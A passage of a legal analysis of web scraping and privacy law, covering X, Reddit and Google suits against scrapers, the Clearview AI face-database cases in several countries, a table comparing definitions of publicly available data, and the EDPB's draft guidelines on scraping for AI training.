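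In the November order, Alsup let X revive its claims about access to its servers. One was trespass to chattels, which in California requires real harm to the equipment. X alleged that scrapers accounted for only 3% to 5% of its traffic but 99% of requests to some parts of the site. It said the scraping forced it to buy 10% to 20% more server capacity, at a cost of more than $100 million a year. X also alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to get around limits on how much each visitor can read. If X can prove these allegations, it may be able to stop large-scale scraping even of posts that anyone can open.

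### Section 1201 and search results

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The standard example is breaking the encryption on a DVD. The section also bans supplying tools or services designed for circumvention. A measure counts only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so damages could be very large against a company that sends millions of automated requests.

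Section 1201 has no exception for works the public can already see. A CAPTCHA too weak to count as a gate under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could therefore still be an access control under copyright law. But a mere request, such as a robots.txt file, is not enough. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein ruled, in litigation against OpenAI, that crawling a website in breach of its robots.txt file does not violate section 1201 (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

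Google has tried to use the section to protect its search results, suing the Texas company SerpApi in December 2025. According to the legal blog internetcases, Google's SearchGuard system uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to distinguish people from bots. SerpApi disguises its automated searches as those of ordinary users and sells the results.

On July 20, 2026, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint. She ruled that SearchGuard did not control access to a copyrighted work when a results page contained none, and she did not let Google amend that part of the complaint. Some results do contain copyrighted works, including licensed images in Google's information boxes, called Knowledge Panels. Google could amend its complaint about those results if it could allege that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard, according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's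 and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed*.

PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) reported that Google amended its complaint in August, adding allegations about what it had promised its licensors and what they had demanded. SerpApi (2026) objected in its motion to dismiss that Google had neither disclosed nor quoted the agreements. The judge dismissed the remaining claims on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to amend again, according to Dobler's *Google scheitert erneut mit der DMCA-Klage gegen SerpApi* (2026).

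Reddit has done better with a stranger version of the same claim. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, the AI search company Perplexity and two other companies in New York, partly over Reddit posts that appeared in Google's search results, so it was relying on Google's barrier to protect posts its users had written. At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let Reddit's main section 1201 claims continue. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports that he found Reddit's injuries were within the "zone of interests" that the law protects.

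Engelmayer dismissed a claim under a separate part of section 1201 that covers tools for defeating copy protection. *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that SearchGuard blocks access to content but does not control what people do with it afterwards. Engelmayer also dismissed Reddit's state-law claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

The New York and California rulings differ partly because of what each company alleged. Reddit's licence to Google names specific prohibited uses, whereas Google had at first asserted only that it held licences in general, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). But Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* points out that Reddit still faces a problem because its users generally keep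 the copyright in their posts. For SearchGuard to operate with their authority, that authority has to pass from each user to Reddit and then to Google. Users who post on an open forum have accepted Reddit's terms, but they have hardly decided to put their posts behind a Google CAPTCHA.

Alsup's concern in the X case applies here too. A platform with a non-exclusive licence would gain the power to exclude others from posts it does not own, this time through a technical barrier. His solution would not help SerpApi, though, because copyright law can displace a state contract claim but not section 1201, which is itself federal law.

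In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) described its service as drawing on "publicly available information". Much of the same material would fall outside California's privacy act because it is publicly available, but public availability is not a defence under section 1201. That section depends on whether the material is copyrighted, which has little to do with how private it is. Copyright may protect a joke on Reddit but not a home address, because it does not cover facts.

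Fair use, which permits some copying of protected works without permission, is a separate issue. It depends mainly on what the copier does with the work and how that affects the work's market. Posting a work on an open page does not remove its copyright. Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025) contrasts Reddit's suit with the many AI cases that centre on fair use.

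### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco in June 2025 using only state law, alleging that Anthropic scraped Reddit users' posts without permission to train Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that most of Reddit's claims were not "qualitatively different" from copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court on March 30, 2026. In her view, Reddit's claims concerned matters that copyright does not cover, such as how and why Anthropic accessed the site, the strain on Reddit's servers and interference with "privacy covenants owed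 to users", as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reported.

Her order is hard to reconcile with Alsup's, which came from the same federal trial court. One explanation is that she decided only which court should hear the case. A defendant generally cannot move a case to federal court just because it has a federal defence, so Anthropic can probably still argue in state court that Reddit's terms conflict with copyright law. The order also did not decide whether Anthropic broke those terms.

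### Whose interest each claim protects

Platforms argue that they enforce these rules on their users' behalf. Meta told Chen that it needed its terms to apply after an account closed so that it could protect users' data. X argued that it could not meet its deletion duties under California's privacy act once someone had anonymously scraped a user's data. It also argued that Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone. Reddit relies on a licence term that requires its partners to delete certain posts when users remove them.

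The argument about deletion has some merit. If a woman removes a Reddit post about her divorce, a licensed partner may have to delete its copy, but a scraper with no such duty can keep it indefinitely. Platforms are also much better able than she is to detect scraping and pay for years of litigation.

Meta's evidence showed that Bright Data had at least once supplied a customer with Instagram data that was not public at the time. Chen pointed out that the data might have been public when Bright Data collected it, and that a user might have changed a privacy setting since then. This helped Bright Data because it meant the company need not have logged in to collect the data. But supplying the data later could still harm a user who had made the profile private because of a stalker.

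A contract claim protects the platform's control over the data, which the platform can sell. X's claimed losses included the fees that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's official data service. Judge Alsup accepted that X's privacy concerns might justify a claim under privacy law, but X had not brought one. He thought the company was content to let others copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid". He also would not let X base an unfair competition claim on harm to its users' privacy, partly because X had not shown that it had standing to sue over their injuries.

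If X sold the same posts to the same buyer, its objection to the copying would disappear, but the people who wrote them would have no more privacy than before. Trespass to chattels has a similar limit, because copying one vulnerable person's profile puts no measurable strain on a server. Copyright gives rights to authors, so the subject of a photograph usually has no claim unless she also took it.

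In a SerpApi press release (2026), the company's founder, Julien Khaleghy, accused Reddit of trying to make money from what its users posted freely. SerpApi sells the same kind of material, so his criticism applies to it too. If Reddit wins, AI companies may have to pay it to license posts they now get from scrapers. Users might benefit from the deletion terms in those licences, but enforcing them would be up to Reddit.

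People described in scraped data have occasionally tried to sue themselves. In Israel, Roni Rachmian and his 17-year-old daughter accused Bright Data of selling minors' personal information from Facebook and Instagram. They had relied partly on Meta's arguments and asked to withdraw their proposed suit in February 2024 because Meta had lost its case, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Israelis Drop Suit Accusing Bright Data of Scraping Minors' Data* (2024). But Meta lost over the meaning of "use" in its terms, and Judge Chen had not considered whether a company may sell a teenager's personal information.

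## One face database and six data items under each definition

People suing over the scraping of their pictures have got further against Clearview AI, a New York company that runs a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a photograph of someone and gets back other pictures that seem to show the same person, with links to the pages they came from. Clearview copied almost all of those pictures from pages anyone could open, so judges and regulators in several countries have had to decide how much that public access matters.

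The British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how Clearview's face database works. Automated programs copy photographs from websites, along with each page's address, any caption and, for social media, the name and description on the profile. Clearview's software turns each face into a long list of numbers, called facial vectors, and stores similar faces close together for quick searching. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. By 2024 it held more than 30 billion, according to the law firm Hunton.

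Clearview's own general crawler skips sites whose robots.txt files disallow search engines, but the programs that outside contractors run for it on particular sites ignore those files. None of these programs bypasses passwords, so a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would face the same difficulty as LinkedIn's claim against hiQ. Most of the litigation has concerned what Clearview did with the photographs after copying them.

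### Illinois and the nationwide settlement

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to get people's written permission before it collects a scan of their face geometry. The act does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric, but it has no exception for scans that a company makes from public photographs. Anyone whose scan a company collects unlawfully can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose.

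Clearview argued that the First Amendment protects the analysis of public photographs. In August 2021 a state judge in Chicago refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the company by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). She accepted that Clearview's work involved some protected expression, but applied a fairly lenient constitutional test because the act restricts face scans regardless of the message they serve. Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, of the federal trial court in Chicago, took a similar view in a group of class actions in February 2022. Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, and the parties later settled, so neither court gave a final judgment on the defence.

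Under the ACLU settlement of May 2022, Clearview must let Illinois residents opt out and may not give private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act. The company also stopped making vectors from pictures whose location data or web addresses pointed to Illinois. The location filter probably misses most pictures of people there, since Clearview estimated that only 2% of its images came with location data.

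The class actions covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement offered the class the value of a 23% stake in the company, about $51.75 million at a January 2024 valuation. The class would receive money if Clearview went public or was sold, if someone bought the stake, or if a court-appointed official demanded 17% of the company's revenue in place of the stake. Each class member from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each member from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else in the class would get one. Coleman approved the deal in March 2025.

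The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states, threw out that approval on July 13, 2026. Judge David Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI*, found that nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share. All eight original class representatives had refused to agree to the settlement, and class counsel had replaced them with four others, all from the favoured states. Hamilton did not object in principle to paying people with a stake in the company, or to a deal that let it carry on. Biometric Update reports that 23 state attorneys general had opposed the settlement. The parties now have to negotiate again or go to trial.

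Hamilton's opinion also indicates that the photographs' public availability was a much better defence against a general claim than against a statute on face scans. Outside the four named states, the class had pleaded little more than unjust enrichment, a general claim that Clearview had profited unfairly. Hamilton called that claim speculative, noting that the plaintiffs accused Clearview only of scraping and analysing photographs "already posted and publicly available on the internet", not of hacking or deception. If a woman in Chicago and a woman in Cleveland had posted similar portraits on the same day, the settlement would have valued the Chicago claim at ten times the other. That ratio is only a rough guide, since Hamilton did not decide whether it was fair.

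### Fines in Europe

European regulators have not accepted public availability as a defence. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in March 2022, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and Greece and France each imposed the same amount later that year. The Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in a decision of May 16, 2024, bringing the four fines to €90.5 million. Heise's *Clearview* explains that because the company has no office in the European Union, every national regulator can act against it, but only for people in that regulator's own country.

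The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the photographs. According to flib.nl's *Dutch DPA fines for GDPR violation*, it also decided that a photograph does not fall under the exception for sensitive data that someone has manifestly made public merely because it is online. This fits the EU court's ruling in the Meta case, which required a deliberate choice by the person concerned. Under the *Schrems* ruling, the exception covers only the data a person actually made public, and even a woman who chose to publish her portrait has not published a set of facial vectors.

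The fines have had little visible effect. The Dutch regulator said Clearview had continued the violations after the investigation, and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* adds that the company can no longer appeal, because it never objected to the decision, and that the regulator might pursue its directors personally. Clearview says European law does not apply to it. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria.

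### The British appeal

In May 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7,552,800. It also ordered the company to delete UK residents' data and stop collecting what was "publicly available on the internet" (ICO, 2022).

The ICO's *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) rejected as "wholly misconceived" any suggestion that anyone may use people's pictures for any purpose because people post them voluntarily. Many of the pictures are posted by others. People who post their own may later make them private, and there was no sign that Clearview would then delete its copies. People would also not expect a company to put their photographs in a worldwide database for police searches. In its written response, Clearview disputed only the ICO's jurisdiction and did not argue that it had complied with the law if the law applied.

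A tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the regulation. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on October 6, 2025. It held that the exclusion for state activities does not cover a private company that sells services to foreign governments.

The Upper Tribunal also had to decide whether Clearview's work related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain, because otherwise the law would not apply to a company with no British office. It held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring if someone may later use the data to profile a person, even if no human is watching. On this reading, a foreign company can come under British law by building a database of open pages, before anyone searches it.

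The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether the fine was justified, but gave Clearview permission to appeal first. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case from October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*), and does not appear to have given judgment yet. All three grounds of appeal concern the reach of the law, so if Clearview wins, it will escape the fine without any court having accepted that public photographs are free to use.

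### Canada's list

Canadian privacy law generally requires consent, with an exception for publicly available information. Unlike California, Canada defines such information by a closed list of sources. The federal regulation covers telephone directories that let people opt out, professional and business directories, public registries, court and tribunal records, and publications such as magazines, books and newspapers if the person provided the information. For professional and business directories, registries, and court or tribunal records, the use must also relate directly to the purpose for which the information appears there. California's privacy act originally had a similar condition for government records, but the legislature removed that condition before it took effect.

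Alberta has its own Personal Information Protection Act and a very similar list. Its regulation covers information in a publication if it is reasonable to assume that the person provided it. Alberta's privacy commissioner decided that social media pages were not publications in this sense. In December 2021 the commissioner ordered Clearview to stop offering its service in Alberta, stop collecting Albertans' images and delete those it had, according to a summary on Mondaq.

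Clearview challenged the order, and Justice Colin Feasby of the Alberta Court of King's Bench ruled in May 2025. He found the commissioner's narrow reading of the list reasonable, but held that the list and the consent requirement together violated freedom of expression. An ordinary search engine also copies personal information from open pages, and it cannot ask everyone for permission. Feasby removed the words about magazines, books and newspapers, so that "publication" could include what people deliberately post online without privacy settings.

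The order against Clearview still stands because Alberta's act separately requires a reasonable purpose, according to iNFOnews' *Alberta’s personal information protection law ruled partly unconstitutional*. Feasby left in place the commissioner's finding that Clearview did not have one.

Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, reads the ruling as letting search engines use what people publish about themselves "without restrictions". That reading goes too far if it means that the purpose no longer matters, since Clearview lost on that point. The ruling could still affect the rest of Canada. Another commentary on Mondaq describes it as strong support for the view that the federal exception is unconstitutional too, though the ruling does not bind the federal privacy commissioner.

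### Six items under five laws

The table below compares how five American and European laws treat six kinds of data. It assumes that each law applies to the people and companies involved, that any sale is large enough to fall under the Justice Department's bulk data rule, and that the buyer under Memorandum 504 (01) is an intelligence agency. "Public" means an item qualifies as publicly available under the law in question. In the last column, "open" means reading the item online does not count as unauthorised access. An asterisk marks a doubtful answer that no court has settled.

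| Item | CCPA | GDPR | Bulk data rule | Memorandum 504 (01) | CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address in a deed | Public | Protected | Public | Public | Probably open if the county's site has no login* |
| Professional profile readable without login | Public, but not inferences from it | Protected | Probably public* | Public | Probably open* |
| Friends-only post about an illness, recopied to an open page | Probably protected* | Protected as sensitive data | Unclear* | Public | Probably open* |
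| A year of phone location bought from a broker | Probably protected as sensitive data* | Protected | Protected | Public if companies can buy it; probably Sensitive CAI* | Not relevant to the buyer |
| Stolen database posted openly | Protected, unless the company made a reasonable mistake | Protected | Protected | Unclear* | Probably open to later readers, though not to the thief* |
| Face template made from an open photograph | Probably protected if the person did not know* | Protected as sensitive data | Probably protected* | Depends on who makes and sells it* | Applies only to access to the photograph |

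The answers in the CFAA column depend mainly on *hiQ*, a preliminary ruling that does not bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit.

The friends-only post is harder to classify under California's act. The woman who wrote it limited it to a specific audience, so the clause on information that others pass on should not apply. But a company may see only the open copy and assume that she posted it there, and the act protects that belief if it is reasonable. The belief is plausible if the page carries her name and picture, but much less plausible if the copy is a screenshot on someone else's account. Under the bulk data rule, the post is public only if it is "lawfully available" in widely distributed media. The friend who copied it may have broken a promise or a website's terms without breaking any law, and one open page may not count as widely distributed. Memorandum 504 (01) has neither condition.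 The friend probably did not violate the CFAA, because she had permission to see the post, and under *Van Buren* her motive for opening it does not matter.

A professional profile fits the bulk data rule's example of an open-access source fairly well. But the profile has to be public when the company sells the data, and the woman may have closed it by then.

The laws differ most on phone location. Under California's act, it would lose protection only if a court read the clause on passed-on information literally, a reading Consumer Reports warned about. The bulk data rule covers precise location data from more than 1,000 American devices, and a broker's private file is not an open-access source. Under the memorandum, the same file is publicly available if any corporate customer can license it. A year of movements shows where someone sleeps and worships, so an agency would struggle to argue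 that the file was not Sensitive CAI, which requires extra approval. *Chatrie* did not decide whether the agency would also need a warrant to buy the file.

The important word for the stolen database is "lawfully", which appears in California's act and the bulk data rule but not in the memorandum's definition. The 2011 guidance for intelligence analysts does not settle the point. Someone who downloads the data from an open forum is probably not breaking the CFAA, because the forum's own computer does not restrict access. Other laws, such as those on trade secrets or stolen financial data, might still apply.

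California's act leaves some doubt about whether a company that makes a face template has "collected" it. Clearview does not seem to rely on the argument that it has not. Hamilton noted that Clearview had extended its opt-out programme, or stopped doing business, where new state laws such as California's required it.

The Upper Tribunal's findings suggest that a template made from a public photograph is not itself public under the bulk data rule, although a seller might argue that it is, since anyone could calculate it. Clearview's vectors do not work in any other company's system. They are not available on an open page, and nobody can reproduce them without Clearview's software.

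Under the memorandum, Clearview's face database may not be publicly available, because Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. It is probably still commercially available information (CAI), since other companies sell face searches to the public, and its size should make it Sensitive CAI. Oddly, the rules on Sensitive CAI would not apply if an agency scraped the same photographs and made its own templates, because it would not have bought the data.

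### Where the definitions part

Most of the differences in the table come from six questions:

1. Who made the information public? Europe's exception for sensitive data requires the person herself to have done so, and Alberta's rule for publications asks whether she probably did. California also accepts the media and, in some cases, people she told. The memorandum does not distinguish between her and anyone else, which is why the recopied post counts as public there.

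2. Did it become public lawfully? California's act and the bulk data rule both require this. The question matters less in Europe, where personal data stays protected either way, although a company that knowingly uses stolen data will find it harder to justify its interests.

3. Who can reach it? The CFAA depends on whether there is a gate, and a login page may be enough. The bulk data rule refers to wide distribution, which an obscure open page may lack. For the Defense Department, access within a closed military community can be enough.

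4. Does payment count as public access? It does under the memorandum and, for widely distributed sources, under the federal privacy rule for banks, but probably not under the CFAA or the bulk data rule. A newspaper archive and a broker's location file both cost money, but only the archive's publisher meant the public to read it.

5. Does combining facts change their status? In California, a company can put a thousand public records in one file and owe nobody anything until it draws an inference. The bulk data rule has thresholds for volume but leaves public records out of the count. The Strasbourg court went the other way in *Satakunnan*, where it accepted limits on bulk publication of tax records that anyone could request one at a time. The memorandum is in between, since a large volume of data can make a purchase sensitive, but not if the agency gathers the data without buying it.

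6. Does later use matter? Under the CFAA it does not, as *Van Buren* made clear. California ignores the purpose for government records but considers it for faces. In Europe and Alberta the purpose can make the copying unlawful from the start. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has no exemption for public records at all and depends almost entirely on use.

A company can often answer the questions about lawfulness, access and payment before it copies a page. It can only guess who posted the material, as the recopied post shows, and the answers about combination and use can change years later, when it merges two files or writes new software. Rules based on access are therefore much easier to follow, but they do little to restrict Clearview, because its photographs were on open pages, free to view and mostly lawful to read, and the strongest objections in Illinois, Alberta and Europe were to the face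 database it built from them.

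## How privacy law applies to scraping for model training

Clearview copied open web pages to identify the people on them. Developers of language models copy many of the same pages, but mostly for examples of writing and for facts, and they seldom care who a particular author is. European data protection law applies to these developers because a page that names someone contains personal data, regardless of why they copy it. In the United States, state privacy acts may cover almost none of this copying.

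The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping, adopted on July 7, 2026, are the most detailed guide to the European duties. The consultation closed on October 30. In mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still listed only the first version, and a final version was not expected before the end of the year, according to *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Hengesbaugh thinks major structural changes are unlikely. The guidelines will not bind courts, but the regulators who wrote them are the ones who would investigate a developer.

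### Who the draft covers, and why consent fails

The draft applies to private organisations that train generative AI on data from outside sources, whether they scrape it themselves, hire a contractor or acquire a ready-made dataset. It does not cover companies that train on data they hold about their own users, or data brokers that scrape pages and hold the results for others without training models themselves. The GDPR still applies to both.

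EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in its comments that the EDPB's draft omits brokers. Much of the draft's advice covers steps to take before scraping starts, such as deciding which data is needed, and a broker collecting for many possible customers may take none of them. The omission does not create a legal loophole, because a developer that buys the dataset is responsible for its own use of the data. But EPIC is right that a buyer's precautions come too late to limit what the broker collected. EPIC also wants the EDPB to declare that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful, which would go much further than the draft.

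The EDPB rules out consent because a scraper has no relationship with the people on the pages it copies and usually cannot identify them all, let alone ask them beforehand. A missing robots.txt file does not substitute for their consent, since the website's operator decides whether to have one. That leaves legitimate interests as the legal basis. A developer may not yet know what a general-purpose model will do, so the draft recommends that the developer at least specify whether the project is commercial or scientific and whether the model is for internal or outside use.

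### Notice and filters

If a developer relies on a public notice because it can't reasonably contact everyone, the notice should list the sources as fully as possible, describe the crawler, and explain which types of source are missing from the list and why. The EDPB also considers it good practice to publish a searchable list of the scraped pages' addresses, with the dates of collection. If the developer acquired the dataset, it should tell people how to contact the company that scraped it.

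The legal blog Privacy World describes such a notice as "addressed to everyone and, in practice, read by no one". This is probably true of an ordinary privacy policy, but a searchable list could be useful even if few people looked at it. For example, a patients' group could search for its own forum and warn its members. The weakness is that the list is optional.

The EDPB's draft also suggests an opt-out list that people can join before any scraping takes place. To use it, they have to know that the developer exists and supply enough information to identify themselves on the sites in question, then do the same for every other developer. Californians can reach every registered data broker with one request through DROP, but the draft includes no similar system for AI developers.

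Most of the remaining advice is about collecting less data. Before scraping, a developer should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what to collect, and filter out types of information it does not need, such as bank transactions and locations. It should skip sites used mainly by children and sites that use robots.txt, a CAPTCHA or similar measures against scraping. During and after collection, it should use software that recognises personal data by its format, and replace or disguise any personal data that remains where feasible.

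Filters based on format work well for phone numbers and social security numbers, but badly for a sentence such as "my sister's chemotherapy starts on Monday", which has no distinctive format and may identify the sister to anyone who knows who wrote it. Excluding whole sites, such as medical forums, catches more of these sentences, but it also discards harmless text and misses what people write about their relatives' illnesses on other sites, such as cookery blogs.

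### How the EDPB strikes the balance

The EDPB identifies several harms that weigh against a developer. People lose control of information they published for another purpose. Those who write under pseudonyms may censor themselves if a model could be used to identify them, especially a model connected to a web search tool. Developers also cannot easily delete a person's data from a model once it has been trained.

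Much then depends on whether people could reasonably expect developers to scrape their data. In Example 4 of the draft, the EDPB concludes that someone who uploads data to an open platform can expect this, because the platform does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible. In Example 5, users cannot reasonably expect scraping because the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it does not allow AI training on their data.

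The two users may have posted the same words with the same hopes, but they are treated differently because of choices the platforms made, possibly for commercial reasons. A platform that blocks scrapers may be selling a developer a licence to the same posts, as Reddit does. Example 4 also fits poorly with the EDPB's own warning that telling people about a use does not by itself mean they can reasonably expect it.

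Zyte, a scraping company, has criticised this part of the draft from the opposite side. In *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*, its chief legal officer, Sally-Anne Hinfey, argues that robots.txt, a 30-year-old web standard, should not become a legal barrier, and that making it one will create accidental monopolies. Zyte has an obvious interest, but a robots.txt file is a poor guide to users' wishes. The draft partly accepts this, because it gives such measures weight in judging expectations if people know that the site has them. Few users have ever looked at a robots.txt file, so the platform's public statement in Example 5 is much better evidence of what they expected.

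The developer in Example 7 would generally pass the balancing test. It trains a text model only on open pages where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public, and it excludes copyrighted work if the rights holders have objected to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation, restricts harmful outputs, names its sources and helps people use their rights. By contrast, the company in Example 6 collects public voice recordings for a voice generator without any extra safeguards and cannot rely on legitimate interests.

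Few large training sets would match Example 7. The EDPB takes the phrase "manifestly made public" from the rule on sensitive data and applies it here to all personal data. A newspaper profile, an encyclopedia biography and a friend's account of a wedding all contain personal data that the people described did not publish themselves. A developer that uses such pages may still pass the test, but the example does not show how.

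Data protection regulators may be poorly placed to apply the condition on copyright. According to Privacy World, they cannot normally decide whether a scraper has infringed a website's rights, and they lack the licences and other evidence they would need. European law also makes another body, the AI Office, responsible for supervising whether developers of general-purpose AI respect copyright opt-outs. The condition makes some sense as a sign of whether a developer respects other people's limits, but it protects the author of a page, who may not be the person the page describes.

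According to the draft, leaving out pages that require a login is one of the measures that can tip the balance in a developer's favour. Personal data on such pages is not freely accessible.

The EDPB also suggests excluding some pages from scraping even though they have no login, if people cannot be expected to know how accessible their data is. Examples are an online directory where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, and a social network that sends a scraper data an ordinary user would not see, such as timestamps. This approach is nearly the reverse of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley rule on telephone books and closer to practical obscurity, because it depends on what people understand about their exposure as well as whether the page is open.

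### What remains in a trained model

The draft builds on Opinion 28/2024, which the EDPB adopted on December 17, 2024, at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish regulator had asked, among other things, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Hamburg's regulator had argued that language models do not store personal data. The EDPB did not accept this as a general rule and said regulators must judge each model individually. It considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary prompts, is insignificant.

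The opinion also covers models that were trained unlawfully. If the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, so the earlier breach should not make that use unlawful. If the model still contains personal data, the breach may affect whether later use is lawful, and a different company that deploys the model should make a reasonable check on how the developer trained it. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to prevent memorisation, but preventing it gives people no more control over the original copying.

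The blog Privacy World argues that the scraping guidelines rely too much on filters on a model's output. The filters may stop the model from repeating a woman's address, but the address remains in the model's weights, so the blog considers the intrusion just as large. That overstates the intrusion for most people, who would suffer more from strangers learning their address than from a model storing it. The objection is stronger for models that anyone can download, because users can run them without the developer's filters.

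### Borrowing a rule from search engines

Sensitive data is the hardest part of the problem, because a large crawl will almost certainly include some that the people it describes did not make public themselves. The EDPB addresses this by drawing on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court.

Four people in France had asked Google to remove links from the results for their names. Some links led to reports of a man's conviction for sexual assaults on children, and another led to an article that identified a man as a former spokesman for the Church of Scientology. The court held that the prohibition on sensitive data covers search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine's duty arises when someone asks it to remove a result, so it does not have to check every page before indexing it.

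The EDPB considers that the reasoning can extend to AI training if four conditions hold:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways.
- The developer collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite trying not to.
- The developer cannot tell, or can tell only with difficulty, whether and how far the pages contain sensitive data, and so cannot keep it all out.
- The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the spread of such data.

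The last condition requires much more work than Google had to do. A developer must filter out sensitive data before collection, delete any it later finds, test whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and monitor the finished system's output. It must also delete sensitive data from its datasets when someone makes a plausible request. If methods of making a model forget specific data become reliable, the developer should consider those too.

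Privacy World's main objection is that the EDPB extends the court's leniency towards search engines to model developers, who cannot offer the remedy that justified it. The court could be lenient because search engines can always provide a remedy for an individual. If Google removes a link, anyone can search for the person's name and check that it has gone. A developer cannot remove one person from a trained model in this way, and can only try to stop the model from outputting what it retains.

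A defender of the EDPB could reply that a model usually does less harm than a search engine. A search for someone's name leads the reader to the page about his conviction, whereas a model may retain nothing from a page that appeared only once in its training data. This argument is reasonable for people with few pages about them, but weaker for someone whose conviction was reported in dozens of newspapers, because models are more likely to memorise information that is repeated in their training data.

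The conditions also conflict, because better filters for sensitive data make it harder for a developer to claim that such data was too difficult to identify. A developer can probably satisfy both conditions by filtering the obvious cases and arguing that the rest were too difficult to identify, but the draft does not specify how much sensitive data the developer may leave unfiltered. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the result as a set of measures for building a "defensible position" and concludes that the guidelines do not resolve the basic tension between large-scale training and the GDPR's focus on individuals.

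Without an approach like the one in *GC and Others*, regulators would have to prohibit nearly all large language models or ignore the rule on sensitive data, and neither option is attractive. The EDPB's compromise is workable, but a court may decide that only legislators can make it.

### Meta's training on public posts

A German court had already used *GC and Others* in this way. In 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, then paused the plan after the Irish regulator intervened. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, with training set to start on May 27. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training.

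The court refused on May 23, 2025. It found, on a preliminary assessment, that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Training needed large amounts of data that Meta could not fully anonymise, and the court saw no less intrusive alternative that would be equally effective. The posts were already open to everyone, including search engines. Meta had told users about its plans, and they could object or make their posts private before training started. Meta had also said it would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

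The court reasoned that users who openly post sensitive data about themselves have made it public. A post may also reveal sensitive data about someone else, such as a friend's illness. Relying on *GC and Others*, the court held that the prohibition applies to this data only once that person asks for its removal. The EDPB is stricter in its later draft, where it expects developers to look for sensitive data and delete it without being asked.

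The ruling helps scrapers less than it seems to. Meta could contact its users and receive their objections through their accounts, but a company that copies strangers' blogs usually has no such channel. The EDPB's scraping guidelines do not cover Meta's plan, because the company was using data from its own services. The court also ruled in urgent proceedings with limited time for evidence, so the decision does not settle the law. And the friend with the illness may have no Facebook account and no idea that the post exists, in which case a right to ask for its removal would help him very little.

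### The Irish and Italian regulators

Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies under the GDPR because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It let Meta's training proceed in May 2025 after the company improved its notices, simplified its objection form and added other safeguards. Hamburg's regulator had considered acting against Meta separately but dropped the idea after the Cologne ruling.

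The Irish regulator acted more forcefully against X, going to Ireland's High Court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, X's AI model. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected between May and August 2024, and the case ended in September. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether X had used public posts lawfully.

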